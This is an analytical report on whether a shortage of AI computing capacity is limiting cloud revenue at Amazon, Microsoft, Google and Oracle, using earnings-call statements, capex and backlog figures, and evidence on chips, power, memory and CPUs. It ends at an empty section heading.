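# Is cloud revenue limited by a shortage of AI compute? The evidence from earnings calls

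## How computing capacity becomes cloud revenue

Cloud computing means renting computers over the internet. Customers such as banks and AI labs pay for the processing, storage and software they use, and the provider owns or leases the data centres. The few very large providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, are known as hyperscalers. Much of their growth now comes from AI compute, the capacity for training and running AI models. It consists of accelerators, chips built for AI calculations (such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium), and the servers, networks, buildings and electricity they need.

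Since 2023 these companies have repeatedly told investors that customers want more capacity than they can supply. A provider is capacity-constrained when it lacks the usable capacity to serve all the demand at its current prices. Some executives have also said that the shortage holds down sales. In October 2025 Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, could not give an exact number but thought it "safe to say that [revenue] could be higher", as CIO Dive reported. If that is right, cloud companies' growth rates partly reflect how fast they can build capacity, and investors who treat those rates as a measure of customer demand for AI are misreading them.

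### The main providers and their sales

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the largest of these businesses, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects it to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 (Bishop, 2026, *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years*). Microsoft's quarterly results included a dollar figure for its cloud platform, Azure, for the first time (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reported that Google Cloud had just recorded its highest growth rate ever. Oracle is much smaller, and its quarters end a month earlier than the others', so its closest matching quarter runs from June to August (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Oracle Q1 FY2027*).

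| Business | Quarter | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | July–September 2026 | $46.0 billion | 39% | Bishop |
| Azure | July–September 2026 | $33.2 billion | 48% | Bishop |
| Google Cloud | July–September 2026 | $30.7 billion | 103% | Haranas |
| Oracle cloud infrastructure | June–August 2026 | $7.4 billion | 121% | 24/7 Wall St. |

The rows measure slightly different things. Google Cloud includes Workspace, the office software that Google sells by the seat, and TPU systems that customers buy outright and install in their own data centres. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said that growth without those systems was still very strong, but Haranas gives no figure. Google earns revenue from a rented machine over years but from a sold one around delivery, so a burst of TPU deliveries can lift one quarter's sales without adding to the capacity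 that Google rents out.

Until September 2026, Microsoft's quarterly reports gave only a growth rate for Azure. When Microsoft announced that it would report Azure revenue in dollars, it also narrowed the definition of Azure to exclude GitHub, its code-hosting service, along with other developer services, a security assistant and healthcare products (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft finally puts a dollar figure on Azure*). Under the new definition, Azure revenue for April to June 2026 was $29.4 billion and growth was 42%, compared with 43% under the old one. The narrower definition makes Azure revenue a better measure of rented computing, but still a limited one, because the public figures do not show how much of it comes from OpenAI (eWeek, 2026, *Microsoft to Report Azure Revenue Quarterly, but Margins Remain Undisclosed*).

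Oracle's row leaves out its cloud applications, such as accounting and personnel software. Those brought in another $4.2 billion and grew by only 10%, according to *甲骨文(ORCL.US)AI豪赌迎来回报* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. With applications included, Oracle's cloud revenue was $11.6 billion, up 62%, about half the growth rate in the table.

### From a forecast to a sale

Providers usually state capacity in units of electrical power because power limits how many chips a site can run. Oracle delivered 850 megawatts of capacity to customers in June to August 2026, with more than 300,000 GPUs, according to 龙 in *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese-language account of the company's call with analysts. That is a little under 3 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the power for other equipment.

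Cloud providers begin planning capacity by forecasting how much computing customers will want, and where, several years ahead. They rarely publish how long each later step takes. The usual estimates are rules of thumb, and actual times vary a good deal from site to site.

The provider first secures land and a contract for electricity, which commonly takes one to three years. A grid connection in a crowded region can take longer. Permits add to the wait. In September 2026 Oracle was still applying for an air permit in New Mexico, where it plans to generate power on site with fuel cells, and working out a grid supply with regulators in Wisconsin. Construction had started at both sites, so building can overlap with securing power and permits.

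The building, with its cooling and electrical equipment, takes roughly another one to two years. Large sites open in stages. At Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, six of eight buildings, with 75% of the planned capacity, had been handed over to customers by September 2026. 龙 reports Oracle's argument that, because of this phasing, a delay at one site should not cause a large revenue shortfall in any single quarter.

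Providers order chips perhaps six to twelve months before delivery is due, while the building is still under construction. They need the chips to arrive when the building is ready, because chips that arrive early lose value in a warehouse and a finished building earns nothing until it has chips.

Installation and testing then take weeks, sometimes a few months. Microsoft calls this interval, from loading dock to working service, "dock-to-live". On its 29 July 2026 call, the company said it had cut the interval for new GPUs in its largest regions by nearly 50% over the previous year, but did not give the number of days (Microsoft, 2026).

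The next step is allocation, in which the provider decides which customers, products and research teams receive scarce capacity. This often adds no delay, because the largest customers sign up for capacity long before it exists. But allocation determines whether the capacity produces any cloud revenue. If a provider keeps a cluster for first-party use, meaning its own products and research, whatever the cluster earns appears as subscription or advertising revenue, or does not appear at all.

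A small customer can start using a rented machine within minutes, while an AI lab may need weeks to move a large training job. Once the customer starts, revenue follows almost at once, because accounting rules let the provider recognise revenue (count it as earned) as it delivers the service. The provider recognises revenue month by month from customers who pay by use, and usually in even instalments from those who reserve capacity. Money paid in advance does not count as revenue until the provider delivers the service.

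These steps overlap somewhat, and together they take roughly three to five years. For a cluster that first earned rent in July to September 2026, the provider probably began looking for land and power in 2022 or 2023, broke ground in 2024, and ordered the chips in the second half of 2025. The search for land and power would have started around the time ChatGPT appeared, when few forecasts are likely to have anticipated what followed. Today's decisions also commit companies about that far ahead. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, listed $1.08 trillion of commitments in its October 2026 filing, some of them running past 2031. That total covers the whole company and may include commitments unrelated to computing.

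A provider can still add some supply within a quarter by installing capacity faster, getting more work out of the chips it has, or renting finished capacity from a neocloud, a newer company such as CoreWeave or Nebius that mainly rents out accelerators. Microsoft reported that its Copilot assistants were handling four times as much work on the same infrastructure as they had at the start of 2026. It credited similar efficiency gains and earlier delivery of new capacity for Azure's better-than-expected growth from April to June.

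Revenue also depends on when in the quarter new capacity goes live. Suppose a cluster would earn $900 million if customers rented all of it for all 90 days. If it goes live on day 31, it earns $600 million, and if it goes live on day 81, it earns only $100 million. The provider ends the quarter with the same capacity in each case. This is one reason the number of data centres or megawatts at the end of a quarter is a poor guide to that quarter's sales, and why Microsoft warns investors that the timing of capacity can move Azure's growth rate up or down.

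### Capex and backlog

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lasting assets such as data centres and servers, and it appears in the accounts before the revenue those assets generate. Microsoft reported $41 billion of capex for April to June 2026, roughly two thirds of it for short-lived equipment, mainly processors. In January to March, Alphabet spent about 60% of its technical infrastructure investment on servers and 40% on data centres and networking, according to its *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). This split is more useful than the total for predicting supply, because a server may generate revenue within months, while a new building may take years to do so.

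Companies also differ on which leases they count as capex. Microsoft includes finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases, but not operating leases, which they treat as ordinary renting. The classification depends partly on how much of an asset's life the lease covers. In July 2026 Microsoft raised the assumed life of its data centres from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease covers the whole of the shorter life but only 60% of the longer one, so more of the company's future leases will count as operating leases and fall outside capex. Microsoft lowered its capex forecast for calendar 2026 to about $175 billion for this reason alone, and said that its investment plans had otherwise not changed. Capex can therefore fall over time, or differ between companies, because of accounting rather than investment.

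Backlog, which filings call remaining performance obligations (RPO), is contracted revenue that the provider has not yet recognised. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* release puts the company's commercial backlog at $677 billion at the end of September 2026, more than ten times the $63.9 billion that all its cloud products brought in that quarter. In July, Microsoft expected to recognise about 30% of its backlog within twelve months. Oracle expects about half of its $664 billion backlog to become revenue within 36 months. The AI contracts it signed from June to August 2026, worth more than $30 billion, will bring in no revenue before June 2027.

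### What happens on an earnings call

Most statements about shortages come from earnings calls, the conference calls that listed companies hold with investors and analysts after publishing quarterly results. The calls follow a set pattern. On Microsoft's July call, the head of investor relations opened with a legal notice. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, then discussed products and infrastructure, and Hood went through the results line by line before turning to the outlook. These prepared remarks are scripted, and the company posts them on its website straight afterwards. Analysts from banks and brokerages can then ask one question each. The first question, from a UBS analyst, was about customers' choice of AI models, not capacity.

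The outlook contains guidance, the company's forecast for the coming quarter or year. Microsoft's guidance for July to September 2026 was Azure growth of about 45% in constant currency, and actual growth was 48%. Constant-currency growth is calculated as if exchange rates had not changed since the year before. For example, Alphabet's revenue in January to March 2026 rose by 22% in dollars but by 19% in constant currency. When a provider is short of capacity, its guidance is largely a forecast of how much capacity it will deliver, so a result above guidance may only mean that some machines came online sooner than planned.

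The legal notice at the start helps protect the company from lawsuits over its forecasts. Under a US law, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally cannot win a lawsuit over a forecast that turned out wrong if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Even without adequate warnings, investors have to prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. The protection covers only statements about the future, so it applies when an executive says a shortage should last until next summer but, in principle, not when an executive says demand exceeds capacity today.

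Executives' statements about current shortages deserve some weight, but less than a number in audited accounts. Accounting rules do not require a company to report the orders it could not fill, so outsiders have little to check the claim against. Executives also have an incentive to cite a shortage, because it makes heavy capex look prudent and lets them attribute disappointing growth to limited supply rather than weak demand.

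### The question in exact terms

Forgone revenue is the additional revenue a provider would have earned in a quarter, at that quarter's prices, with more capacity. A shortage limited cloud revenue in that quarter if this amount was above zero.

The words "in that quarter" are there because a customer who waits from August to November still pays eventually, so the provider loses three months of rent but may keep the contract. The words "at those prices" are there because nearly any business could find more customers by charging less. "More capacity" has to mean machines of the kind customers were waiting for, installed and powered in a place those customers could use.

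If the $900 million cluster went live on day 31 when it could have been ready on day 1, the lost cloud revenue would depend on how the cluster would have been used in those 30 days. If customers would have rented all of it, the provider lost $300 million. If they would have rented only two thirds of it, the provider lost $200 million. If the provider would have spent the month training its own models on the cluster, it lost no cloud revenue, even though every customer on the waiting list went without capacity.

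## What executives have said about shortages since 2023

Executives' statements about shortages vary widely in strength. The mildest is that supply is "tight", which can describe a provider that still serves all its customers with little capacity to spare. A stronger one is that demand exceeds supply, so some customers wait or go elsewhere. Some executives have gone further and said that revenue or growth would have been higher with more capacity. The strongest statements include an estimate of how much higher, but almost no executive has given one.

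The table gives the earliest clear statement of each kind.

| Company | Supply is "tight" | Demand exceeds supply | Revenue or growth would have been higher | A figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | – | December 2023 | Implied, March 2025 | None for revenue |
| Microsoft | – | April 2024 | October 2025 | January 2026, partial |
| Amazon | – | October 2024 | February 2025 | None |
| Google | February 2025 | February 2025 | April 2026 | None |

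The dates of these statements depend partly on what analysts asked. In her prepared remarks, Hood usually says only that demand exceeds supply, and she linked the shortage to lost revenue only when an analyst raised it.

### The early statements

In its July 2023 annual report, Microsoft listed GPUs among the things its data centres depended on. This was a risk warning and did not mean the company had run short.

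In December 2023 Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said that customers had contracted for billions of dollars more cloud capacity than the company could supply, and that it was expanding 66 data centres and building 100 more. Those billions refer to signed contracts, which usually run for years, so they are not lost revenue. In March 2024 Oracle said that demand for its AI infrastructure substantially exceeded supply. In June 2025 its chief executive, Safra Catz, said the company was still turning customers away or giving them later start dates.

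Microsoft's Hood said on 25 April 2024 that near-term demand for AI was slightly above available capacity. The company has repeated this on most calls since, in stronger terms and about more of its business. Microsoft (2025) told investors on 29 October that demand was "significantly ahead" of capacity and exceeded supply across workloads, not only in AI. Microsoft (2026) said on 29 April that demand also exceeded supply across customer segments and regions, and that it was trying to bring GPUs, ordinary processors and storage online faster. On the July 2026 call, Hood described the imbalance as "a relatively extreme moment".

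Andy Jassy of Amazon was quicker to link the shortage to growth. On 31 October 2024, he said AWS could have served more demand with more capacity, and that nearly every provider was in the same position. On 6 February 2025, after AWS grew 19% in a quarter, he said it could be growing faster without capacity limits. That May, he said more capacity would let AWS help more customers and bring in more revenue.

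Google used milder language for longer. On 4 February 2025, Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said the company had ended 2024 with more cloud demand than capacity. She called the situation "tight", and mostly kept to that word for the rest of 2025. In April 2025 she also warned that Google Cloud's growth could vary from quarter to quarter depending on when new capacity became available, much as Microsoft warns about Azure.

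A year later, on the April 2026 call, Alphabet chief executive Sundar Pichai said Cloud revenue would have been higher if Google had been able to meet demand. This is a much stronger claim than "tight", because it concerns revenue in a quarter that had already ended. But it is also harder to disprove than it seems, since nobody outside Google can calculate what that revenue would have been.

### Hood's answer in October 2025

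The fullest public account of how a shortage affects revenue came near the end of Microsoft's call on 29 October 2025. Brad Zelnick, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, asked Hood whether she could quantify the effect of Azure's capacity shortage on revenue. He also asked whether customers might take their work elsewhere, and how Microsoft was reducing that risk.

Hood said the effect on revenue in a given quarter was always hard to quantify precisely, but that Azure probably bore most of it because Microsoft met other needs first. Those needs included the growing use and sales of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software, as well as Copilot Chat, security features and GitHub. She said Microsoft had worked hard to limit the effect, but had been short of capacity in Azure and had been clear about that.

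She then added two priorities she had mentioned less often before, which were capacity for product engineers and for the AI researchers Microsoft had hired over the previous year and a half. She said the researchers' work was already improving products customers used, and that giving them capacity directly affected Azure. She could not give an exact number, but said it was "safe to say that the number could be higher".

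Hood's last sentence is a little vaguer than the press coverage suggested. She said "the number", which CIO Dive replaced with "[revenue]" when it quoted her. That is a fair reading, since Zelnick had asked about revenue. Hood may have meant Azure's growth rate, but the direction is the same in either case.

More importantly, Hood was talking only about Azure. GPUs that run Copilot still help Microsoft earn subscription revenue, so an estimate of Azure's forgone revenue would overstate what the company as a whole lost.

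Hood said little about the other half of the question, and did not say whether customers had left or how many were waiting. Two days later, Foley (2025) wrote in *Microsoft Q1 FY'26 earnings* that it was unclear how large the effect was on current and future Azure customers.

On Microsoft's next call, in January 2026, Hood gave a partial figure. She said Azure's growth would have been "over 40" percent, rather than the reported 39%, if Azure had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters. This figure reflects how Microsoft divided new GPUs between Azure and its other uses, and excludes demand that Azure could not have met even with all of them.

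### The calls of July and October 2026

By the summer of 2026, executives were predicting a longer shortage than before. In July, Jassy said that Amazon's capacity would fall short of demand in 2026 and probably in 2027.

If he is right about 2027, his later forecast that AWS will grow more than 40% that year depends more on how much computing capacity AWS can build than on how much customers want to buy.

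Microsoft and Alphabet held their next calls on 28 October, and Amazon reported a day later. Oracle had already reported in September.

Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* that Hood said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Her wording was no stronger than in 2024. The new information was that some capacity from outside suppliers had arrived late, which also held Microsoft's capex for the quarter to $45.2 billion, less than analysts had predicted.

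Despite the delays, Azure's revenue was about $850 million above the $32.32 billion that analysts had forecast, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*. Microsoft now expects the late capacity, GPUs it had arranged to rent from other companies, to arrive between January and June 2027, according to *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the call by the market-research company AlphaSense. Microsoft still forecast that Azure would grow by 49% to 50% in constant currency from October to December, with efficiency gains making up for part of the delayed capacity.

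That week, Jassy said Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, which is around 6,200 a day or roughly 570,000 a quarter. Oracle delivered more than 300,000 GPUs from June to August, or about one every 26 seconds. The comparison is rough because Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs do different amounts of work, as do chips of different generations. The pace of installation also doesn't show how large the shortage is, or whether there is one, because that depends on how many chips each company needs.

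Google described demand for its TPUs as "extraordinary", according to a headline by Haranas. Strong demand does not by itself imply a shortage, so this adds little to what Pichai said in April.

### Forecasts of when supply would catch up

Since late 2024 these companies have also told investors how long the shortage might last. In some statements they predict relief by a certain date, and in others they say only that the shortage will last until at least a certain date.

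| Date of statement | Company | What it expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2024 | Microsoft | Supply and demand to start matching up in January–June 2025 | Missed |
| 29 January 2025 | Microsoft | AI capacity roughly in line with near-term demand by the end of June 2025 | Missed; Microsoft dropped the forecast in April |
| 6 February 2025 | Amazon | Limits on capacity to relax in July–December 2025 | More capacity arrived, but the shortage continued |
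| 10 March 2025 | Oracle | Delays to components to ease in June–August 2025 | Hard to score, as the forecast concerned parts and not demand |
| 30 April 2025 | Microsoft | Some AI shortages after June 2025 | Correct |
| 23 July 2025 | Google | Tight supply into 2026 | Correct |
| 30 July 2025 | Microsoft | Shortage until December 2025, with hopes of improvement by then | Missed; Microsoft extended it in October |
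| 31 July 2025 | Amazon | Several quarters to solve the problem, with improvement each quarter | Still short a year later |
| 29 October 2025 | Microsoft | Shortage until at least the end of June 2026 | Correct; still short in July 2026 |
| 29 October 2025 | Google | Tight supply through 2026 | Correct so far |
| 29 April 2026 | Microsoft | Shortage until at least the end of 2026 | Still short in October 2026 |
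| July 2026 | Amazon | Shortage in 2026 and probably 2027 | Too early to score |

Microsoft changed its estimate of when the shortage would end the most often. In January 2025 Hood expected supply and demand to be roughly in balance by the end of June. That October, Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, asked her whether AI was in a bubble. "I thought we were going to catch up," she said. "We are not." In April 2026 she expected the shortage to last at least until the end of December, so the expected wait had grown from about five months to at least eight.

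After the summer of 2025, Microsoft switched to forecasting only the shortage's minimum length. Its forecast of a shortage "through at least June 2026" would still be correct if the shortage lasted longer. Microsoft's later forecasts are therefore more accurate mostly because they are less specific. Hood gave no new date in her January and July 2026 outlooks.

The scope of Hood's forecasts also widened. She had expected AI capacity to come into balance with demand by June 2025, but the AI shortage lasted longer than that. By October 2025 she was describing a shortage across workloads, and by April 2026 it included storage and ordinary processors.

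Jassy's February 2025 forecast that the limits would start to relax was partly right. AWS's growth rose from 17% in April to June 2025 to 20% in the following quarter, and had reached 39% by July to September 2026. AWS could hardly have grown that fast without a lot of new capacity. But Jassy had also given listeners reason to expect the gap between demand and supply to narrow, and by July 2026 he was forecasting that it would probably last into 2027.

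### The data-centre leases Microsoft gave up in 2025

In early 2025 Microsoft was telling investors that it was short of AI capacity while also cancelling data centre leases. On 21 February analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen wrote that the company had cancelled US leases for a couple of hundred megawatts with at least two private operators and had let some preliminary agreements lapse. A second note, on 26 March, said that Microsoft had abandoned projects totalling about 2 gigawatts in the US and Europe over the previous six months, and that Google and Meta had taken over some of the space.

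TD Cowen inferred that Microsoft had secured more capacity than its forecast of demand required. The analysts attributed this partly to Microsoft's decision not to support some additional training work for OpenAI. In January OpenAI had announced Stargate, a data-centre venture with partners including Oracle and SoftBank, and Microsoft had stopped being its exclusive cloud provider. Many investors concluded more broadly that demand for AI was weakening.

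Microsoft replied that it was well placed to meet current and growing demand and had added more capacity in the previous year than in any year before. It said it might slow or adjust its plans in some areas but would keep growing strongly in all regions. Its plan to spend about $80 billion in the year to June 2025 had not changed.

On 30 April, less than ten weeks after the first note, Hood told investors that shortages of AI capacity would continue beyond June because demand was growing faster than expected. Satya Nadella said on the same call that Microsoft had always adjusted its leases and building plans, and that it needed capacity in the right places.

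A company can give up data centre leases and still run short of capacity. Data centres take so long to open that most of the abandoned projects could have added little capacity to Azure in 2025, so abandoning them is a poor explanation for that year's shortage.

The projects TD Cowen counted may matter more for 2026 and 2027. Microsoft said it added about a gigawatt of capacity in January to March 2026 and another in April to June. At that pace, the 2 gigawatts TD Cowen counted would equal roughly half a year of additions. Some of those projects might never have opened, and others might have opened late or in places where Microsoft did not need them. Still, 2 gigawatts is a large amount for a company that has since told customers to wait. By September 2025 Microsoft was signing contracts to rent GPUs from the neocloud Nebius, and the capacity that arrived late in 2026 was rented capacity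 of this sort.

Nadella said on the October 2025 call that Microsoft had also declined some demand it could have served, because it was too concentrated in one customer, place or kind of equipment. He was answering Kash Rangan, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, who had asked about business that another hyperscaler had supposedly taken from Microsoft. Nadella said Microsoft wanted a fleet that it could switch between outside customers, its own products and research. A vast site built to train one lab's models is poorly suited to that aim. Microsoft chose to refuse such work, so any revenue it gave up by doing so should not be counted as a loss from the shortage.

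TD Cowen's inference may well have been right about Microsoft's expectations. In January 2025 Hood was forecasting that capacity would match demand by June. A company that believed this had good reason to shed capacity planned for later years, as Microsoft did. But many investors were wrong to infer actual demand from Microsoft's expectations.

### Why the dates slipped

The simplest explanation for the missed dates is that demand grew faster than the companies had planned for. Microsoft's recent record supports this. In October 2025 Nadella said the company would roughly double its data-centre footprint over two years, and in April and July 2026 he said it was on track. Its large site in Wisconsin opened six weeks early. Azure's growth also beat Microsoft's guidance by between one and four percentage points in each of the four quarters from October 2025 to September 2026. If late building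 were the main reason for the continuing shortage, Microsoft would probably have missed construction targets and had at least some disappointing quarters.

This is better evidence for 2026 than for the earlier misses, since Nadella's doubling plan came after them. Late deliveries also contributed. In October 2024 Hood said that some capacity from outside suppliers was running late and would arrive in the first half of 2025, and two years later she again reported delays from outside suppliers. But a delay of a few months does not easily explain a shortage that has lasted over a year longer than forecast in January 2025.

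Amazon and Google also remained short of compute for longer than they had first suggested, so a mistake at one company is less likely to be the whole explanation. A surge in demand would have affected all of them, and so would late chips or delays in getting power from the grid, because they buy from many of the same suppliers.

The planners still made a mistake if they underestimated demand, and Microsoft's clear misses were all too optimistic. After the first miss, a forecaster would ideally have pushed back the expected end of the shortage far enough that the next forecast was as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. In July 2025 Hood pushed it back by six months, which was not enough.

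She may have had good reasons for caution. A provider loses some sales if it builds too little, but it may have to pay for empty buildings for 15 years if it builds too much. In July 2026, when Moerdler asked how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry overbuilt, Hood said that the company could slow its purchases of processors and change the timing of construction. Expanding quickly is much harder because power and buildings have long lead times. A sensible company might therefore accept a high risk of shortage, but that would not excuse telling investors that the shortage was about to end.

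The missed dates also fit a more cynical reading, that a company keeps moving the date back for as long as a shortage is a convenient explanation.

I'd expect that company, though, to blame capacity for every disappointment, and Microsoft did not.

In January 2025 Hood attributed weaker growth in the non-AI part of Azure to problems with Microsoft's own sales efforts. The abandoned leases suggest that the company really did expect the shortage to end and acted on that belief, to its later disadvantage.

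That is evidence that Hood's forecasts were sincere, but it does not show how much revenue the shortage cost. From April to June 2025, AWS grew by 17% and Azure by 39%, and Amazon and Microsoft both said they were short of capacity. Shortages may have slowed both businesses, but they cannot on their own explain why Azure grew more than twice as fast.

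## What is short: chips, power, buildings, memory or ordinary processors

AI compute needs several inputs in roughly fixed proportions, so the scarcest one determines how much a provider can sell. If a provider has enough chips to use 1.2 gigawatts of power but powered buildings for only 1.0, it can rent out 1.0 gigawatts. Buying more chips would not increase that amount. Opening another 0.1 gigawatts of buildings would add 0.1, but opening 0.5 instead would add only 0.2, because the chips would run out.

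The idle chips would be expensive. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the cost of an AI data centre at $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. At $35 billion per gigawatt, 0.2 gigawatts of chips without a building would tie up about $7 billion.

A provider short of power can still raise output somewhat by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. Microsoft said in July 2026 that its Maia 200 chip did 40% more work per watt on the company's own AI models.

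Executives mostly blamed accelerators in 2023 and 2024, and powered buildings in 2025. In 2026 they have added memory and ordinary processors.

### Accelerators in 2023 and 2024

The best early evidence came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's AI chips. In September 2023 its chairman, Mark Liu, said that the bottleneck was a packaging step called CoWoS, which mounts a processor and its memory side by side on a shared base. TSMC could meet only about 80% of customers' needs and expected the problem to last about a year and a half. TSMC had no cloud growth of its own to make excuses for, and it more than doubled its packaging capacity in 2024.

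Waiting times fell sooner than Liu's forecast implied. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated in February 2024 that the wait for Nvidia's AI chips had dropped from 8–11 months to 3–4 months. Two months later, Hood said for the first time that demand for AI exceeded Microsoft's capacity. Either the chips were not yet in working servers, or something other than chips had begun to limit Microsoft's capacity.

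A new generation of chips then brought new delays. In February 2025, Jassy told investors that AWS could be growing faster and cited late chips from outside suppliers, the ramp-up of Amazon's own Trainium2, power, and motherboards. A company with hundreds of data centres can be short of different things in different places, so there may not be a single bottleneck.

### Powered buildings in 2025

Nadella said in a podcast interview in December 2024 that Microsoft was limited by power, not by the supply of chips. In January 2025 Hood told investors that the company was short of "power and space". In July 2025 Jassy called power the single biggest constraint at AWS.

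Nadella gave the best-known description of this shortage on the BG2 podcast, released at the start of November 2025. He said a company could end up with "chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", and that this was his problem at the time. Microsoft lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings with power, cooling and room for computers. Its position resembles the earlier example of a provider with 1.2 gigawatts of chips and 1.0 gigawatts of buildings. Nadella did not say how many chips were waiting, so the size of Microsoft's gap is unknown.

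Electricity markets offer evidence that does not depend on cloud executives. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of twelve other US states, uses auctions to set what it pays power plants to be available in a future year. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to about $270 for the following year. For the year starting in June 2027, it reached the cap of about $333, and PJM still fell 6.6 gigawatts short of its reserve target. Plant closures and changes to the auction rules explain part of the rise, but PJM also cited growing demand from data centres.

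Connection queues are weaker evidence, although people quote them more often. By late 2025 large users had asked the Texas grid operator for more than 200 gigawatts, over twice the state's record peak demand. Developers often apply in several places for one project, and most of those requests will probably never become data centres. Developers do face long waits, though. In 2024 Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, said the largest data centres might wait up to seven years for a connection.

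Cloud providers could get power in 2025, but only slowly. AWS added 3.8 gigawatts in the year to September, according to S&P Global's *Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft charge ahead on AI capacity build-outs* (2025).

### Memory and its effect on spending in 2026

Accelerators use stacks of fast memory. The US manufacturer Micron says each bit in those stacks takes about three times as much factory capacity as a bit of ordinary memory. As memory makers served the AI market, they had less capacity left for ordinary servers and PCs. In December 2025, Micron said it could supply several key customers with only half to two thirds of the memory they wanted.

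Contract prices then jumped. In February 2026 the market-research firm TrendForce forecast that ordinary memory (DRAM) would cost 90–95% more in January to March than in the previous quarter. By May, TechInsights' *Hyperscaler Earnings Takeaways Q1 2026* (2026) attributed higher capex plans partly to supply constraints, "particularly memory". In July the server maker Inventec expected supply gaps to widen and possibly reduce its shipments (Lee, 2026, *Memory and CPU supply gaps threaten server shipments in 3Q26*).

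Lee also quoted a supply-chain source who said some companies avoid talking about shortages for fear that their suppliers will send scarce parts elsewhere. Hardware companies may therefore have a reason to understate a shortage, while cloud executives have reasons to emphasise one.

The PC market is a good independent check on whether memory is short, because PC makers have no reason to make cloud capital spending look prudent. Microsoft's sales of Windows licences and devices fell by 22% in July to September 2026, and Nadella blamed PC prices, which the cost of memory and storage had pushed up, according to Wheatley.

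When component prices rise, cloud providers have to spend more for the same capacity. In February 2026 Amazon planned to spend $200 billion that year, and in July it raised the figure to $220 billion. Amazon attributed the increase to higher prices for memory and other components, as Millward (2026) reported in *Amazon Q2 Earnings*. By this account, the extra $20 billion covers higher prices for the capacity Amazon had already planned and adds no new capacity.

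Equipment prices must have risen by more than 10%, because the plan also covers buildings, robots and satellites. If servers and similar equipment make up about 60% of the planned spending, roughly the share Alphabet reports for its own technical infrastructure, their prices rose by about 17% relative to the February plan.

The same problem affects comparisons between years. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's capital spending in 2025 was $128 billion, so the 2026 plan is 72% higher, or 56% higher without the $20 billion. Even the lower figure may overstate the growth in capacity, because memory prices had already risen sharply by February and the original plan probably allowed for some of the increase.

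Amazon, unusually, published an amount for the effect of higher component prices on its capex. Microsoft said only that its $41 billion of capex in April to June included this effect. Hood added that newer customer contracts could reflect those prices. If so, higher component prices can raise a provider's revenue as well as its capex without adding any capacity.

### Why AI agents need ordinary processors

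The central processing unit, or CPU, is the general-purpose processor in every server. A chatbot runs mostly on accelerators such as GPUs. An agent also runs programs, searches files and operates websites, and those steps run mostly on CPUs. Much of the practice work that labs give their models during training also runs on CPUs. Nvidia's standard server for its H100 accelerator, launched in 2022, had two CPUs for eight GPUs, while some data centres for agents now need about one CPU per GPU.

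Nadella told investors in July 2026 that CPUs were "just as important as GPUs" for running agents. The same month, *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity* (Hsiao, 2026) described how the shortage had spread from accelerators to memory and networking equipment, and then to CPUs. Intel and AMD were reportedly pushing Chinese cloud companies into long-term purchase commitments, which buyers rarely accept for parts they can get at any time.

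Forecasts of CPU demand from agents still need checking, and one estimate looks far too high for now. DoNews' *AI智能体推高需求，服务器CPU交付周期延长至25-30周*, a machine-written summary of TrendForce research, reports that Meta's personal agent, Muse, gives each user a virtual machine with two virtual processors, and that this has created demand for millions of extra CPUs. A large server CPU provides roughly 200 virtual processors, and just over 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts by October, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Even if all those accounts ran day and night, they would need about 100,000 CPUs.

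The evidence for the shortage itself is stronger. On 29 October 2026 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said he was "disappointed" that the company could not meet demand (Martin, *Intel's CEO Is 'Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet 'Strong' CPU Demand*, 2026). Intel's data-centre revenue had just risen by 78%, but it sold only about 10% more server chips. The average price rose by 54%, mostly because customers bought more high-end chips, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026). Each high-end chip does more work, so Intel's supply of computing grew faster than its unit sales.

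Some of Intel's problems were specific to the company. Tan cited low yields and slow production in one of its manufacturing processes, and an explosion that killed two workers and closed a factory in Israel. He also cited an industry-wide shortage of substrates, the layered boards on which chips sit inside their packages. Packaging was therefore limiting the supply of CPUs, three years after it had limited the supply of accelerators.

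Intel's problems cannot explain the whole shortage, because the market as a whole grew quickly. TrendForce expects server CPU shipments to rise by 31% in 2026, with Intel supplying about half, according to ServerNews' *TrendForce* (2026). Customers were waiting about 50% longer than usual in September, judging by the figures in 199IT's *TrendForce：2026年CPU交付周期25-30周，较平衡市场接近翻倍* (2026), though the headline's "nearly double" overstates the increase. Longer waits despite rising shipments mean that demand has grown faster than supply.

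The shortage seems to affect mostly the biggest buyers. An executive at a US company that builds systems with Intel chips told Martin that he had not seen such shortages, probably because Dell and Supermicro had secured enough for his business customers. He said hyperscalers ask for everything a supplier has.

### How far the shortage reaches ordinary cloud services

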